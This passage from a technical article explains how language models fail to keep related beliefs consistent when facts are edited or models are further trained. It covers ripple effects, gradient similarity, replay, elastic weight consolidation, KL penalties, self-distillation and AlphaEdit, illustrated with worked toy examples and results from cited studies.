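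Suppose there are only two schools, and eight sentences place a woman at the first and two at the second. Adding one to each count gives probabilities of 9/12 = 75% and 3/12 = 25%. If 70% of people from the first school are film producers, compared with 10% from the second, the chance that she is a producer is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 55%. An edit then states that she went to the second school. If the calculation counts the edit as 1,000 new sentences, one of the two weights Hase and colleagues used, the probability of the second school rises to 1,003/1,012, or 99.1%, and the chance that she is a producer falls to about 10.5%.

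Hase and colleagues edited the language model by training it with rank-1 LoRA on only the new fact, then compared the model's answers with the Bayesian ones. The table covers the edits that should have changed the most likely answer to the dependent question.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the dependent fact | 97% | 1% |
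| Accuracy on the same relation for another subject | 91% | 90% |
| Mean probability error on the edited fact | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Mean probability error on the dependent fact | 0.34 | 0.59 |

Accuracy here is how often the model's answer matches the most likely answer from the Bayesian calculation. On dependent questions it fell from 97% to 1%, apparently because the model kept its old answers after the right ones had changed. In an example from Hase and colleagues, an edit changed where Grace Stone Coates studied. This should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model kept the old answer. Hase and colleagues don't count how many of the other wrong answers were also the old ones.

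Most edits did not change the correct answer to the dependent question, so accuracy on dependent facts across all edits fell only from 93% to 76%. A developer who saw only this average could mistake a complete failure to propagate edits for moderate forgetting.

The model's probabilities were also incoherent before any edit. The average violation was 0.22 for the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1, 0.34 for the rules on "and", and 0.21 for those on "or". The edits barely changed these figures. But the average gap between the probability of a fact and that of the statement that the fact is true grew from 0.40 to 0.52, because the model learned the new fact without learning that statement.

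The main objection is that such a small model never learned logic in the first place. Hase and colleagues accept that it seems to have memorised sentences with "and", "or" and "not" without learning what these words mean, and that a larger model might do better. If the model never learned logic, the violations are weak evidence about editing.

A similar doubt applies to the dependent facts. A model that has memorised 100,000 facts can recall Coates's occupation without having learned that education predicts occupation. It would then have no learned link through which an edit to her education could change its answer about her occupation. To rule this out, one could ask the model for the occupations of people whose education appears in the text but whose occupation does not.

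The Bayesian standard is also debatable. It predicts a person's occupation only from where they studied and ignores sentences that state the occupation directly. Someone who had read many times that Coates was a Hollywood producer could reasonably still believe it after learning that she went to a different university. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that other Bayesian models are possible. The 1% figure is strong evidence that this edit did not spread to dependent answers, but weaker evidence that all of those answers should have changed.

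### Why some beliefs move and others don't

The formula for interference suggests why propagation is so irregular: it contains the inner product of two facts' gradients, but nothing about what the facts mean. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, turned this idea into a measure called GradSim:

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(answer to x), ∇P(answer to y)).

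Here x is the fact to be edited, y is a related fact, and ∇P is the gradient of the probability of the model's answer. The cosine is the inner product of the two gradients divided by the product of their lengths.

In the two-weight model of the ferries, such a measure correctly predicts that training on B (the south pier) will change the answers to both A (the north pier) and C (the total), but it can't show which of them should change. The gradient of each answer is its input, so the cosine is 0.71 between B and A, and 0.89 between B and C. Training on B lowered the answer to A by 0.5 and the answer to C by 1. Of these two answers, only C should have changed, and it should have fallen by 0.5.

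Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B with ROME and MEMIT and tested them on RippleEdits. The models tended to do better on questions about a dependent fact when its GradSim with the edited fact was higher, with correlations as high as 0.85. They found no significant correlation for questions whose answers should stay the same.

The 0.85 correlation may overstate how well GradSim predicts individual answers. The results fall into two clusters, probably successful and unsuccessful edits, and the gap between them can produce a high correlation even if there is little relationship within either cluster. Qin and colleagues also note that they have not shown causation.

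Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, measured a different outcome, namely how far an edit moved the model's output on other facts, whether or not it should have moved. GradSim predicted this only moderately, with rank correlations between 0.31 and 0.69 across three models and five editing methods. A simpler measure, the cosine similarity between the hidden states that the edited fact and the other fact produce in one middle layer, reached 0.70 to 0.92.

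Baser and colleagues chose their 1,000 pairs of facts to cover a wide range of effects, which tends to raise correlations. In a second analysis, the correlation for Llama3 was only 0.62 to 0.71, still well above GradSim's 0.39 to 0.47 on the same measure. Both studies support the view that facts a model stores in similar ways change together.

A language model can store largely unrelated facts in similar ways. Baser and colleagues compared 11,427 facts in GPT-J and linked those with very similar hidden states. Kate Winslet's citizenship was linked to 1,257 other facts. In one cluster of 1,149 facts, 87.9% of the links joined facts about different subjects. Editing any of these facts could affect many answers that don't depend on it.

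Huang and colleagues found that dependent facts updated best when their representations in the model were moderately similar to that of the edited fact. When the representations were very similar but the answers had to differ, the dependent facts could update less well, presumably because one change to the weights had to produce two different results from nearly the same input.

### Negation, repeated answers and other languages

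Qin and colleagues examined three kinds of failure with an edit that changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria.

The first failure involves negation. After the edit, both GPT-2 and LLaMA completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The probability of "Syria" rose almost in step for the statement and its negation, although a rise in one should mean a fall in the other. The gradients for the two were very similar, so the edit raised both. Qin and colleagues' abstract associates all three kinds of failure with very low gradient similarity (GradSim), but they measured high similarity for negation. High similarity helps when two answers should change in the same way, but it does harm in cases like negation, where they should change in opposite ways.

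In the second kind, which Qin and colleagues call over-ripple errors, the model also gives the new answer to related questions where it is wrong. When asked what language DiCaprio speaks, the edited model answered "Syria" instead of "Arabic". (A new citizenship might not change his main language, but "Syria" is wrong either way.) The edit's gradient was more similar to the gradient for answering "Syria" to this question than to the gradient for answering "Arabic". Something similar may have happened in the twenty-fact experiment, where wrong answers often contained material from facts the model had learned later.

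The third kind is transfer between languages. Baichuan was trained on Chinese and English, and Qin and colleagues edited facts in one language and tested them in the other. The model rarely gave the new answer, and the GradSim between the two versions of a fact was close to zero. An edit in English could leave the model with one belief in English and another in Chinese, which is a failure of cross-domain consistency. Baichuan dates from 2023, and later models may share more knowledge between languages.

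Users would notice some of these failures more easily than others. Someone who asks only in English would never notice that the Chinese answer is out of date. The answer "Syria" to a question about language is obviously wrong, so it is less likely to mislead anyone than a plausible but outdated answer.

### Is propagation the goal or a side effect?

Papers on model editing define "ripple effect" differently. Cohen and colleagues use the term for the further changes that an edit requires, which a good method should produce. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, define it as a side effect that editing methods aim to "eliminate". Baser and colleagues also describe ripple effects as unintended changes, but allow that some may be helpful.

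The definition determines which methods score well. Suppose "Arabic" is the right answer to the question about DiCaprio's language after the edit to his citizenship.

| Model's answer | Score for propagation | Score for keeping old answers | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (the old answer) | Wrong | **Right** | None |
| Arabic | **Right** | Wrong | Large |
| Syria | Wrong | Wrong | Large |

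The score for keeping old answers has the same flaw as backward transfer. It measures only how much answers change, so it can't distinguish the right new answer from a wrong one.

Wang and colleagues' method shows how applying the second definition can make a model's beliefs less consistent. After an edit, the method finds the facts whose scores have changed most and retrains the model on their original versions. This repairs accidental damage, but if the edit had correctly changed DiCaprio's language to Arabic, the method could change it back to English. Baser and colleagues propose constraining all the facts that the model stores in a similar way to the edited one, which carries the same risk unless the developer first exempts the facts that should change.

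In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also count any change from a model's original answer as damage. They built a graph of 432,562 facts, linking any two that share an entity. They then used LoRA to teach models false replacements for some of the facts and tested others up to five links away from those. In Qwen3.5-9B, 93.9% of the previously correct answers one link away became wrong, as did 74.6% of those five links away. Answers that appear in many other facts were the most likely to change.

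Most facts that share an entity don't depend on each other logically, so most of these changes are probably real damage. But the count at one link may also include some correct consequences of the false fact.

Links in the graph may not cause the damage either. When Zhang and colleagues taught the same model 100 false facts from CounterFact, it lost 89.9% of its correct answers to questions that shared no entities with them. Gemma 4 lost only 9.3% with another set of false facts, so the damage varies greatly with the model and the data.

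As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues penalise the model for changing its answers to a small set of popular facts. This lowered the average loss in Qwen3.5-9B from 79.8% to 68.0% over the five distances. They chose these facts from parts of the graph with no path to the updated ones, so the penalty does not directly stop the model from changing its answers about the consequences of an update. But the score would also improve if the model became less likely to change answers that should change.

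Huang and colleagues avoid this confusion by listing, for each edit, the facts that should change and the facts that should stay the same, and scoring the two groups separately. On GPT-J, five editing methods correctly updated an average of 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but lost 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit updated more of the dependent facts than ROME (66.8% versus 60.5%), but also lost more of the facts that should have stayed the same (71.2% versus 65.9%). GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts to plan its edits, did best on both measures, with 68.2% updated and 54.5% lost.

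## Does replaying old data keep beliefs consistent?

The two-weight model forgot A because its loss no longer included the error on A while it trained on B. Replay puts that error back into the loss by mixing old data, or generated substitutes for it, into training on the new data. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to work by Lin and Murre in 1992 and Robins in 1995.

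The old data may be stored examples from earlier rounds, general text of the kind used in pretraining, or text that the model itself writes before the update. At each step, the developer draws some new material and some old, and minimises

loss on new material + λ × loss on replayed material,

where λ (lambda) sets how much the old material counts. If λ is 1, the step is −η(g_new + g_old), and the formula for interference becomes

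change in old loss ≈ −η (g_old · g_new + g_old · g_old).

The added term is the squared length of the old gradient. It always pushes the old loss down, but it is zero while the old answers are perfect and grows only as they get worse. Some forgetting therefore happens before replay stops it, as when the ferry model trains on A and B together with the same learning rate of 0.2.

| Steps on A and B together | Weights | Answer to A | Answer to B | Answer to C |
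|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.548) | 0.848 | 0.3 | 1.148 |
| 10 | (0.164, 0.736) | 0.899 | 0.164 | 1.063 |
| 50 | (0.007, 0.989) | 0.996 | 0.007 | 1.003 |
| End of training | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The answer to A falls to 0.848 and then recovers. The model also learns B more slowly. After ten steps its answer to B is 0.164, compared with 0.054 when it trains on B alone. All three answers are right at the end, even though C was never in the training data, because (0, 1) is the only pair of weights that fits both A and B. A deep network could learn A and B equally well and still give the old total for C.

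### Teaching a network about penguins

James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly published a simulation in 1995 that shows what replay does to structured knowledge. Their network, based on one by David Rumelhart, received the name of a living thing and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", and had to produce every correct completion, here "grow", "move" and "fly". It learned about two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish, along with the categories they belong to. After 500 passes through the data, it represented similar things in similar ways.

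They then taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but cannot fly. When they trained it on the penguin alone, the network learned quickly but began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, since the penguin could do everything the fish could, but its answers about birds became much worse. When they interleaved the penguin with the earlier material, the network learned more slowly but eventually got the penguin right, with hardly any damage to its other answers.

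Interleaving can also help a network infer the consequences of a new fact. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly describe teaching a network only that a sparrow is a bird, mixed in with the old material. The network represented the sparrow much like the robin and the canary, so it gave the right answers about the sparrow for properties those two birds share. For properties on which they differ, it gave a compromise between them.

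This is encouraging for consistency, but the conditions were ideal. The network was tiny, and the replay covered everything it had learned. The new facts about the penguin also contradicted nothing in the old data, except perhaps the generalisation that birds can fly. The researchers measured the damage by averaging the network's errors on questions about what each thing can do, and did not count contradictions.

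The simulation was part of a theory of human memory, in which the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and the cortex absorbs them slowly. *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems* (McClelland, 2013) revised the theory to let the cortex learn quickly when new information fits what it has already learned. If language models are similar, replay matters most for exceptions such as the penguin.

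### Mixing in older text

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested replay on eleven years of web pages. They pretrained models with 1 and 3 billion weights on pages from May 2013, then updated them month by month until July 2024. In one version, half the text in each update came from earlier months. The table gives the larger model's loss minus the loss of a model trained on all the months together, so lower is better.

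| Test material | Earlier months, no replay | Earlier months, half replay | Current month, no replay | Current month, half replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 0.082 | 0.007 | −0.011 | 0.007 |
| Wikipedia, unchanged facts | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Wikipedia, changed facts | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.026 | 0.029 |
| Mathematics questions | 0.048 | 0.000 | 0.030 | −0.008 |
| Stack Overflow (programming questions) | 0.017 | 0.027 | 0.045 | 0.065 |
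| PyTorch documentation | −0.020 | 0.020 | −0.002 | 0.032 |

On general web pages, replay removed most of the forgetting but made the model slightly worse at learning the current month's data. Without replay, the gap was 0.082, which means the model's perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly it predicts text, was about 8.5% higher than the comparison model's. With replay, it was 0.7% higher.

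Replay did harm where the material changes quickly, as with PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016. Li and colleagues think that replay gave too much weight to pages from before the release. That problem is more about irrelevant data than outdated facts. The Wikipedia rows are closer to a test of outdated facts. In the current month, replay slightly improved predictions about unchanged facts and slightly worsened those about changed ones. We would expect this if replay reinforces old answers, but the differences are tiny. All these figures measure how well the models predict text, so they can't show whether a model's answers agree with each other.

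Much less replay can be enough when the new training is mild. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) studied a reasoning model trained on repeated solutions, which made its skills easier to lose in later training. Drawing 6.25% of each later batch from the model's own earlier training texts cut its extra loss of performance from 13.1 points to 1.1. The study didn't test replay in its harsher training stages.

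*Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) reports that, in models with about 7 billion weights, replay raised accuracy on tokens from old material by 30.1 points for Mistral, 15.2 for OLMo and 8.1 for Qwen. For Qwen, replaying only factual examples raised accuracy by 8.0 points, and replaying everything except the factual examples raised it by 7.1. Because the gain was similar with or without facts in the replay, this accuracy score is probably a poor guide to whether the model's factual beliefs are still consistent with each other.

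Replay can also help with the new task. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that mixing general text into instruction training was as effective as using 1.87 times as much instruction data. The figure was 1.49 for mathematics and only 1.09 for code. These results also concern loss, not consistency.

### Text that the model writes itself

Developers who don't have the old data can use the model to generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues did this in the experiment where a small model kept all four of its arithmetic and digit skills. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and had it generate examples of the earlier tasks.

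They obtained similar results when they fine-tuned their model with 205 million weights on mathematical text, replaying one old sequence for every four new ones and setting λ to 10. Self-generated text protected the model's old abilities about as well as real pretraining data. It worked best when they penalised changes in the model's probabilities on that text, which is a form of self-distillation.

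The method also worked with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. The model first generated passages from only a start-of-text marker, including the opening of a medical trial report, a piece on Cinderella and some Python code. Marek and colleagues then trained it to write Verilog, a language for describing circuits, while penalising changes in its predictions on those passages. This nearly eliminated the drop in its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary next-token training on text collected for a different model, OLMo 3, increased forgetting, perhaps because that text was new to Llama.

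Replay also makes a low learning rate less necessary. Models trained with replay at a high learning rate needed fewer steps and still forgot little. However, the experiment with Spanish text showed that replay can't create room in a model that is nearly full. Marek and colleagues measured loss and accuracy throughout, but did not test whether related answers agreed.

We can also learn little about individual facts from their results. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, taught Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million weights, the biographies of 100,000 invented people and then those of 20,000 more. Half the text in the second round was replay that the model had generated itself. After ordinary pretraining on such biographies, a model recalled about 81% of the details exactly. After the second round, exact recall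 of details about the original people depended heavily on how the researchers had prompted the model to generate the replay text.

| Prompt for generating replay | Exact recall, half replay | Exact recall, one-tenth replay |
|---|---|---|
| Random snippets of the new biographies | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Special tokens (an older method, LAMOL) | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| Informative snippets of the new biographies (STOC) | 29.8% | 7.2% |

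STOC, the paper's own method, chooses the snippets that receive the most attention inside the model and has the old model continue them. It was by far the best of the three methods but still lost most of the details.

The likely reason is that a modest sample of a model's own writing can represent its grammar, style and common knowledge, but can't include the birthdays of 100,000 people. With stored data, Wang and colleagues found that replaying one biography for every person led to noticeably less forgetting than replaying two each for half of them, although the amount of text was about the same.

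Replay that covers only some facts can create contradictions even when everything in it is true. If it includes a company's city but not its country, the model may keep the first and lose the second. Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing related facts, in the experiment that counted answers lost at increasing distances from an update. In Qwen3.5-9B, penalising changes to randomly chosen facts prevented less than half as much of the loss as penalising changes to popular ones. In Gemma 4, trained on altered facts from MQuAKE, penalising changes to random facts nearly quadrupled the loss, to 35.1%. These scores measure how many answers were lost, not whether the remaining answers agree with the new facts.

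### Old data that is no longer true

Replay treats old data as still true. Suppose the training data contains 30 statements that a company's head office is in London and 10 replayed statements that it is in Paris, all answering the same prompt. If the model gives Paris a probability of p and London the rest, the total loss is

−10 log p − 30 log(1 − p).

The training loss on the 10 old and 30 new statements is lowest when 10/p = 30/(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of giving the outdated answer. This gives p = 0.25. Longer training brings the model closer to that probability, because going lower would raise the loss on the old statements more than it would reduce the loss on the new ones.

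Wang and colleagues derive the same kind of mixture for a simplified one-layer language model. In their theory, training with replay settles on a blend of old and new answers, weighted by their shares of the data. They present this as the reason replay works. The blend helps when the old answers are still right, but it also preserves outdated ones.

A developer who checks only the most likely answer would see London and conclude that the update had succeeded. But the margin between the two answers is only log 3, or about 1.1, so a little more training could bring Paris back. The mix of old and new statements can also differ between wordings of the question. If another wording has 5 new statements and 10 old ones, the best probability for Paris is two in three, and the model will give different cities depending on how the user asks.

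Outdated consequences cause the same problem and are harder to find. An old document might state that the company's head office staff work under French employment law, without mentioning Paris. If there are 30 corrected statements and 10 old ones, the outdated answer again gets a probability of 25%. But news of the move may not mention employment law at all. There are then 10 old statements and no new ones, and the loss is lowest when the model gives the outdated consequence a probability of 100%. Training would teach the model that the head office is in London but its staff work under French law.

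The ferry model shows how one such statement can affect other answers. Before the update, it answered 1.5 to C, the total number of ferries. Suppose the developer replays this answer alongside the correct targets for A and B, which are 1 and 0. No weights fit all three targets. The best compromise is (0.167, 1), which gives 1.167 for A, 0.167 for B and 1.333 for C. All three answers are now wrong, though A and B still add up to C. A deep network could fit all three targets exactly, but then its correct answers for A and B would add up to 1 while its answer for C would be 1.5.

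Self-generated replay is especially prone to this problem because the model writes it before learning the new facts. STOC could make the problem worse because it takes its prompts from the new text. A snippet about the company that moved could lead the old model to write about Paris. This risk did not arise with the invented biographies, because the facts about the second group of people did not contradict any about the first.

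### Filtering or rewriting the replay

A developer can delete outdated statements from the replayed data or rewrite them to match the new facts. Suppose a filter catches 8 of the 10 outdated statements in each case above. The table gives the probability of the outdated answer that minimizes the loss.

| Treatment of the replay | The fact itself (30 new statements) | A consequence (no new statements) |
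|---|---|---|
| No filter | 25% | 100% |
| Delete the 8 statements | 6% | 100% |
| Rewrite the 8 statements | 5% | 20% |

Deleting outdated statements of the fact itself works about as well as rewriting them. But deleting outdated statements of the consequence doesn't change the best answer, because nothing contradicts the two that slip through. In practice, two statements would pull the model toward the old answer more weakly than ten, and the model might not fully adopt it. Still, a developer who can't be sure of finding every outdated consequence has good reason to supply the corrected ones.

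A third option is to add a date. "In 2019, the head office was in Paris" is still true, and it need not compete with London as the answer to a question about today. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) offers some evidence that replay can preserve such history. It reports on further training of Gemma-2-9B-it, a model with 9 billion weights, on real facts whose answers changed between 2001 and 2023. Replay preserved historical knowledge, but for changed facts left out of the replay, the model lost about 25% of the past-year answers it had originally got right. These results measure accuracy about the past and do not show whether the model's current answers are consistent with each other.

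Developers already filter replay data, but for other problems. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, had Llama-3-70B-Instruct generate 100,000 instructions. Three language models answered each one and scored the answers for qualities such as helpfulness and clarity, and the researchers kept the best. This material made up 83% of the training data, and medical questions made up the rest. After training, the model averaged 39.21 on four general benchmarks, compared with 39.00 before training and between 35.91 and 38.81 when the replay data came from public datasets.

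Ding and Wang did not report a run on medical data alone, so their results don't show how much forgetting the replay prevented. Filtering added little, since a single unfiltered answer from Llama to each instruction gave an average of 38.81. The scoring also did not measure whether answers were out of date, and a clear, helpful answer can still be outdated.

Developers often delete near-duplicate pages, which could remove a correction and keep the error. Li and colleagues did so only within each month, because an updated page may differ from the old one in just a few key facts. For future work, they suggest adding timestamps to documents and selecting the most useful old text.

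A more direct filter would give a language model the new fact and ask it to correct each replayed passage. This might catch consequences that a search for "Paris" would miss, since models tend to reason better from a fact in the prompt than from one they have just learned. None of these replay experiments tried it. A fair test would need to count both the outdated statements the filter missed and the true ones it changed by mistake, because each mistaken change would teach the model something false.

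## Does keeping a model close to its earlier state keep beliefs consistent?

Replay protects old answers by training on them again. Regularization instead penalizes moving away from the earlier model or rules out certain changes. Developers can measure the distance between the two models in weights or in outputs. Both measures use the earlier model as the reference, so regularization can also preserve its errors and outdated information.

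### Elastic weight consolidation

A simple penalty would hold every weight near its old value with equal force. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed holding the important weights more tightly. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), trains on a new task B by minimising

loss on B + (λ/2) × Σ F_i (w_i − w*_i)².

Here w*_i is the value of weight i after the old task A, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i is the weight's Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the network's answers to A. F_i is large when a small change in the weight would change those answers a lot. The penalty pulls each weight back toward w*_i in proportion to F_i and to how far the weight has moved.

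Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels differently for each task. Penalizing changes to every weight equally protected the first task but kept the network from learning the second well. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the network learned a series of tasks with little forgetting. EWC also let one network learn several of ten Atari games in turn, though it scored lower than ten separate networks would have. Without EWC, the network never played more than one game well at a time. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) published a replication under the same title, confirming on two digit benchmarks that EWC reduces forgetting but slightly impairs new learning.

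Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that EWC underestimates the importance of some weights. When they added noise to the weights only in directions that F marked as irrelevant to a game, the noise still affected the score.

Their justification for the penalty is Bayesian:

log P(w given A and B) = log P(B given w) + log P(w given A) + a constant.

The penalty approximates the middle term on the right, which summarises what the old data implied about the weights. The formula treats A and B as evidence about the same unchanging thing. This is reasonable for digits, but the penalty still counts a fact in A as evidence after it has gone out of date.

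### The ferries with a penalty on the weights

In the two-weight model, old fact A has input (1, 1), so its answer is equally sensitive to both weights. If we treat the answers as having random errors with a variance of 1, both Fisher values are 1. Training on new fact B with EWC then minimises

½ w₁² + (λ/2) × [(w₁ − 0.5)² + (w₂ − 0.5)²].

With λ = 1, the minimum is at w = (0.25, 0.5). The answers to A and B are 0.75 and 0.25, when they should be 1 and 0.

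EWC uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which has one number per weight. The full matrix also has an entry for every pair of weights, and it records that A depends only on the sum of the two. With it, the penalty becomes

(λ/2) × (w₁ + w₂ − 1)²,

which is zero whenever the weights add up to 1. The first weight can then fall to 0 if the second rises to 1 to compensate.

| Penalty | Weights | Answer to A | Answer to B | Answer to C |
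|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Diagonal, λ = 1 | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Diagonal, λ = 9 | (0.45, 0.5) | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.4 |
| Full matrix, any λ above 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under the diagonal penalty, the errors on A and B always add up to 0.5, and λ only determines how that total is divided between them. At λ = 1, the answer to C is exactly right, even though A and B are each off by 0.25.

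The full matrix does as well as replay here because its penalty is the loss on A itself. In a deep network, the penalty would only approximate that loss near the old weights. The matrix would also be far too large to store, since a model with a billion weights would need a billion billion entries.

### A penalty on the outputs

A developer can avoid this problem by penalising changes in the model's answers and leaving the weights free to compensate for each other. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

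KL(old, new) = Σ P_old(y) × log(P_old(y) / P_new(y)), summed over all possible answers y.

The KL divergence is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. If the old model gives Paris 90% and London 10%, and the new one gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. Marek and colleagues used a penalty of this sort to limit changes in a model's predictions on text it had written.

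How far a model moves from its earlier state may also help explain forgetting when training doesn't penalise that movement. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small network to recognise digits and clothing, then trained it further on digits alone. In the second round it only had to tell odd digits from even ones, so any even label was correct for a picture of a 4. The KL divergence between the old and new networks on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, compared with 58% for the Fisher-weighted change in the weights, which is the quantity EWC penalises.

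### Why reinforcement learning moves a model less

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning on supplied answers, using a Qwen model with 3 billion weights and new tasks in mathematics, chemistry and tool use. Both methods produced similar gains on the new tasks, but reinforcement learning left scores on older benchmarks nearly unchanged, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered them substantially. The reinforcement learning used no explicit KL penalty, a training term that discourages a model's output probabilities from moving away from those of an earlier version.

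In the digit task, for example, suppose the old network labels a picture of a 4 as "4" with a probability of 40%, as "8" with 10%, and as some odd digit with 50%. Reinforcement learning rewards both even labels, and ideally it keeps their old proportions, ending at 80% and 20%. Training on supplied labels could instead teach the network to answer "8" every time. Both networks would answer correctly every time, but the KL divergence of the new answers from the old is log 2 = 0.69 in the first case and log 10 = 2.30 in the second.

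Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning reaches the correct solution closest to the starting model. Their proof uses KL(new, old). KL(old, new) predicted forgetting better, though the difference was small in the digit experiment. They also calculated the correct labels closest to the starting model, and ordinary fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that forgetting depends on the solution a model reaches rather than the algorithm that found it.

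The relationship is weaker in language models. KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the Qwen experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 across several models, methods and datasets, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation if the relationship is linear. Training on a model's own answers may not be the decisive factor either. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compared distillation on the model's own answers with distillation on a teacher's answers and found that forgetting depended mostly on the learning rate. At equal learning rates, models trained on the teacher's answers forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison.

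A penalty can also measure the distance on the wrong data. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the KL divergence on old tasks limits how much of those tasks a model can forget. But GRPO, a popular form of reinforcement learning, normally computes its KL penalty only on questions from the current task, so a model can keep the penalty low and still drift on old tasks.

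It is doubtful how much of this applies to facts. A mathematics problem has many acceptable solutions, and reinforcement learning can favour one close to what the model already produces, but a question such as "Where is the head office?" has one right answer. If that answer is London and the old model gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000, any method that makes the model certain of London has to move the model equally far on that question. Reinforcement learning might not teach the answer at all, because a model that writes eight answers has less than a 0.1% chance of producing London once or more.

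### Self-distillation

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a version of the student as the teacher, with a worked example or source text in its prompt. O'Neill and colleagues' teacher also had the answer in its prompt when they distilled their twenty facts.

The teacher's outputs are close to the original model's because the teacher is almost the same model. On a tool-use task, their KL divergence from the original model's outputs was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the examples. A model with 7 billion weights learned three skills in turn from such a teacher and kept the earlier ones, but with ordinary fine-tuning it lost each skill as it learned the next. The method took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. It also did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in a model with 3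 billion weights, which was too poor at learning from its prompt to be a good teacher.

A teacher can also introduce changes that the task doesn't need. For example, student models trained by Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when they had no text. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) compares a teacher with the closest model that is right equally often. The teacher's extra distance comes entirely from shifting probability among the right answers or among the wrong ones. If forgetting grows with KL divergence, this extra distance causes needless forgetting.

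### AlphaEdit

A penalty lets the model trade some old accuracy for new learning. AlphaEdit, the method of Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, sets a hard constraint instead. Like ROME and MEMIT, it treats a weight matrix W as a store that turns a key k, which represents the subject and relation of a fact, into a value Wk, which leads to the answer. Let K₀ be a matrix whose columns are the keys of the facts to protect. AlphaEdit multiplies every proposed change Δ by a projection P, chosen so that PK₀ = 0. The edited matrix then gives

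(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀,

so the protected keys produce the same values as before. In the ferry model, protecting A in this way removes the part of each step that lies along A's input (1, 1). The first gradient for B, (0.5, 0), becomes (0.25, −0.25), and with a learning rate of 0.2 the weights move to (0.45, 0.55). The answer to A stays at exactly 1 while the model moves on to (0, 1).

In a language model, K₀ comes from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia. So many keys leave few directions completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treat nearly unused ones as free. This makes the guarantee approximate, and it does not cover facts outside the sample. After 2,000 edits to LLaMA3, the model preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But its score for leaving similar facts about other subjects unchanged fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, which was still better than MEMIT's 51.6%.

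Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same figures as the original study for editing facts and for leaving similar facts unchanged. The original study stopped at 3,000 edits. When they continued, performance declined after about 5,000 edits. Large numbers of edits also weakened the models' general abilities and made them less likely to refuse harmful requests. Results on newer models were uneven. In Llama3.2-1B, for example, the score for leaving similar facts unchanged fell from 85.1% to 60.0%.

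### Four snapshots of Wikipedia

Few studies test separately whether a model updates changed facts and whether it keeps unchanged ones over several rounds. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) does so with Wikipedia snapshots from 20 November 2025, 1 December 2025, 1 January 2026 and 1 February 2026. Each pair of consecutive snapshots supplied 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing. Another 50 facts stayed the same throughout and never appeared in training. The model was Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched off. Each score is the share of answers that roughly matched the reference, averaged over eight attempts per question.

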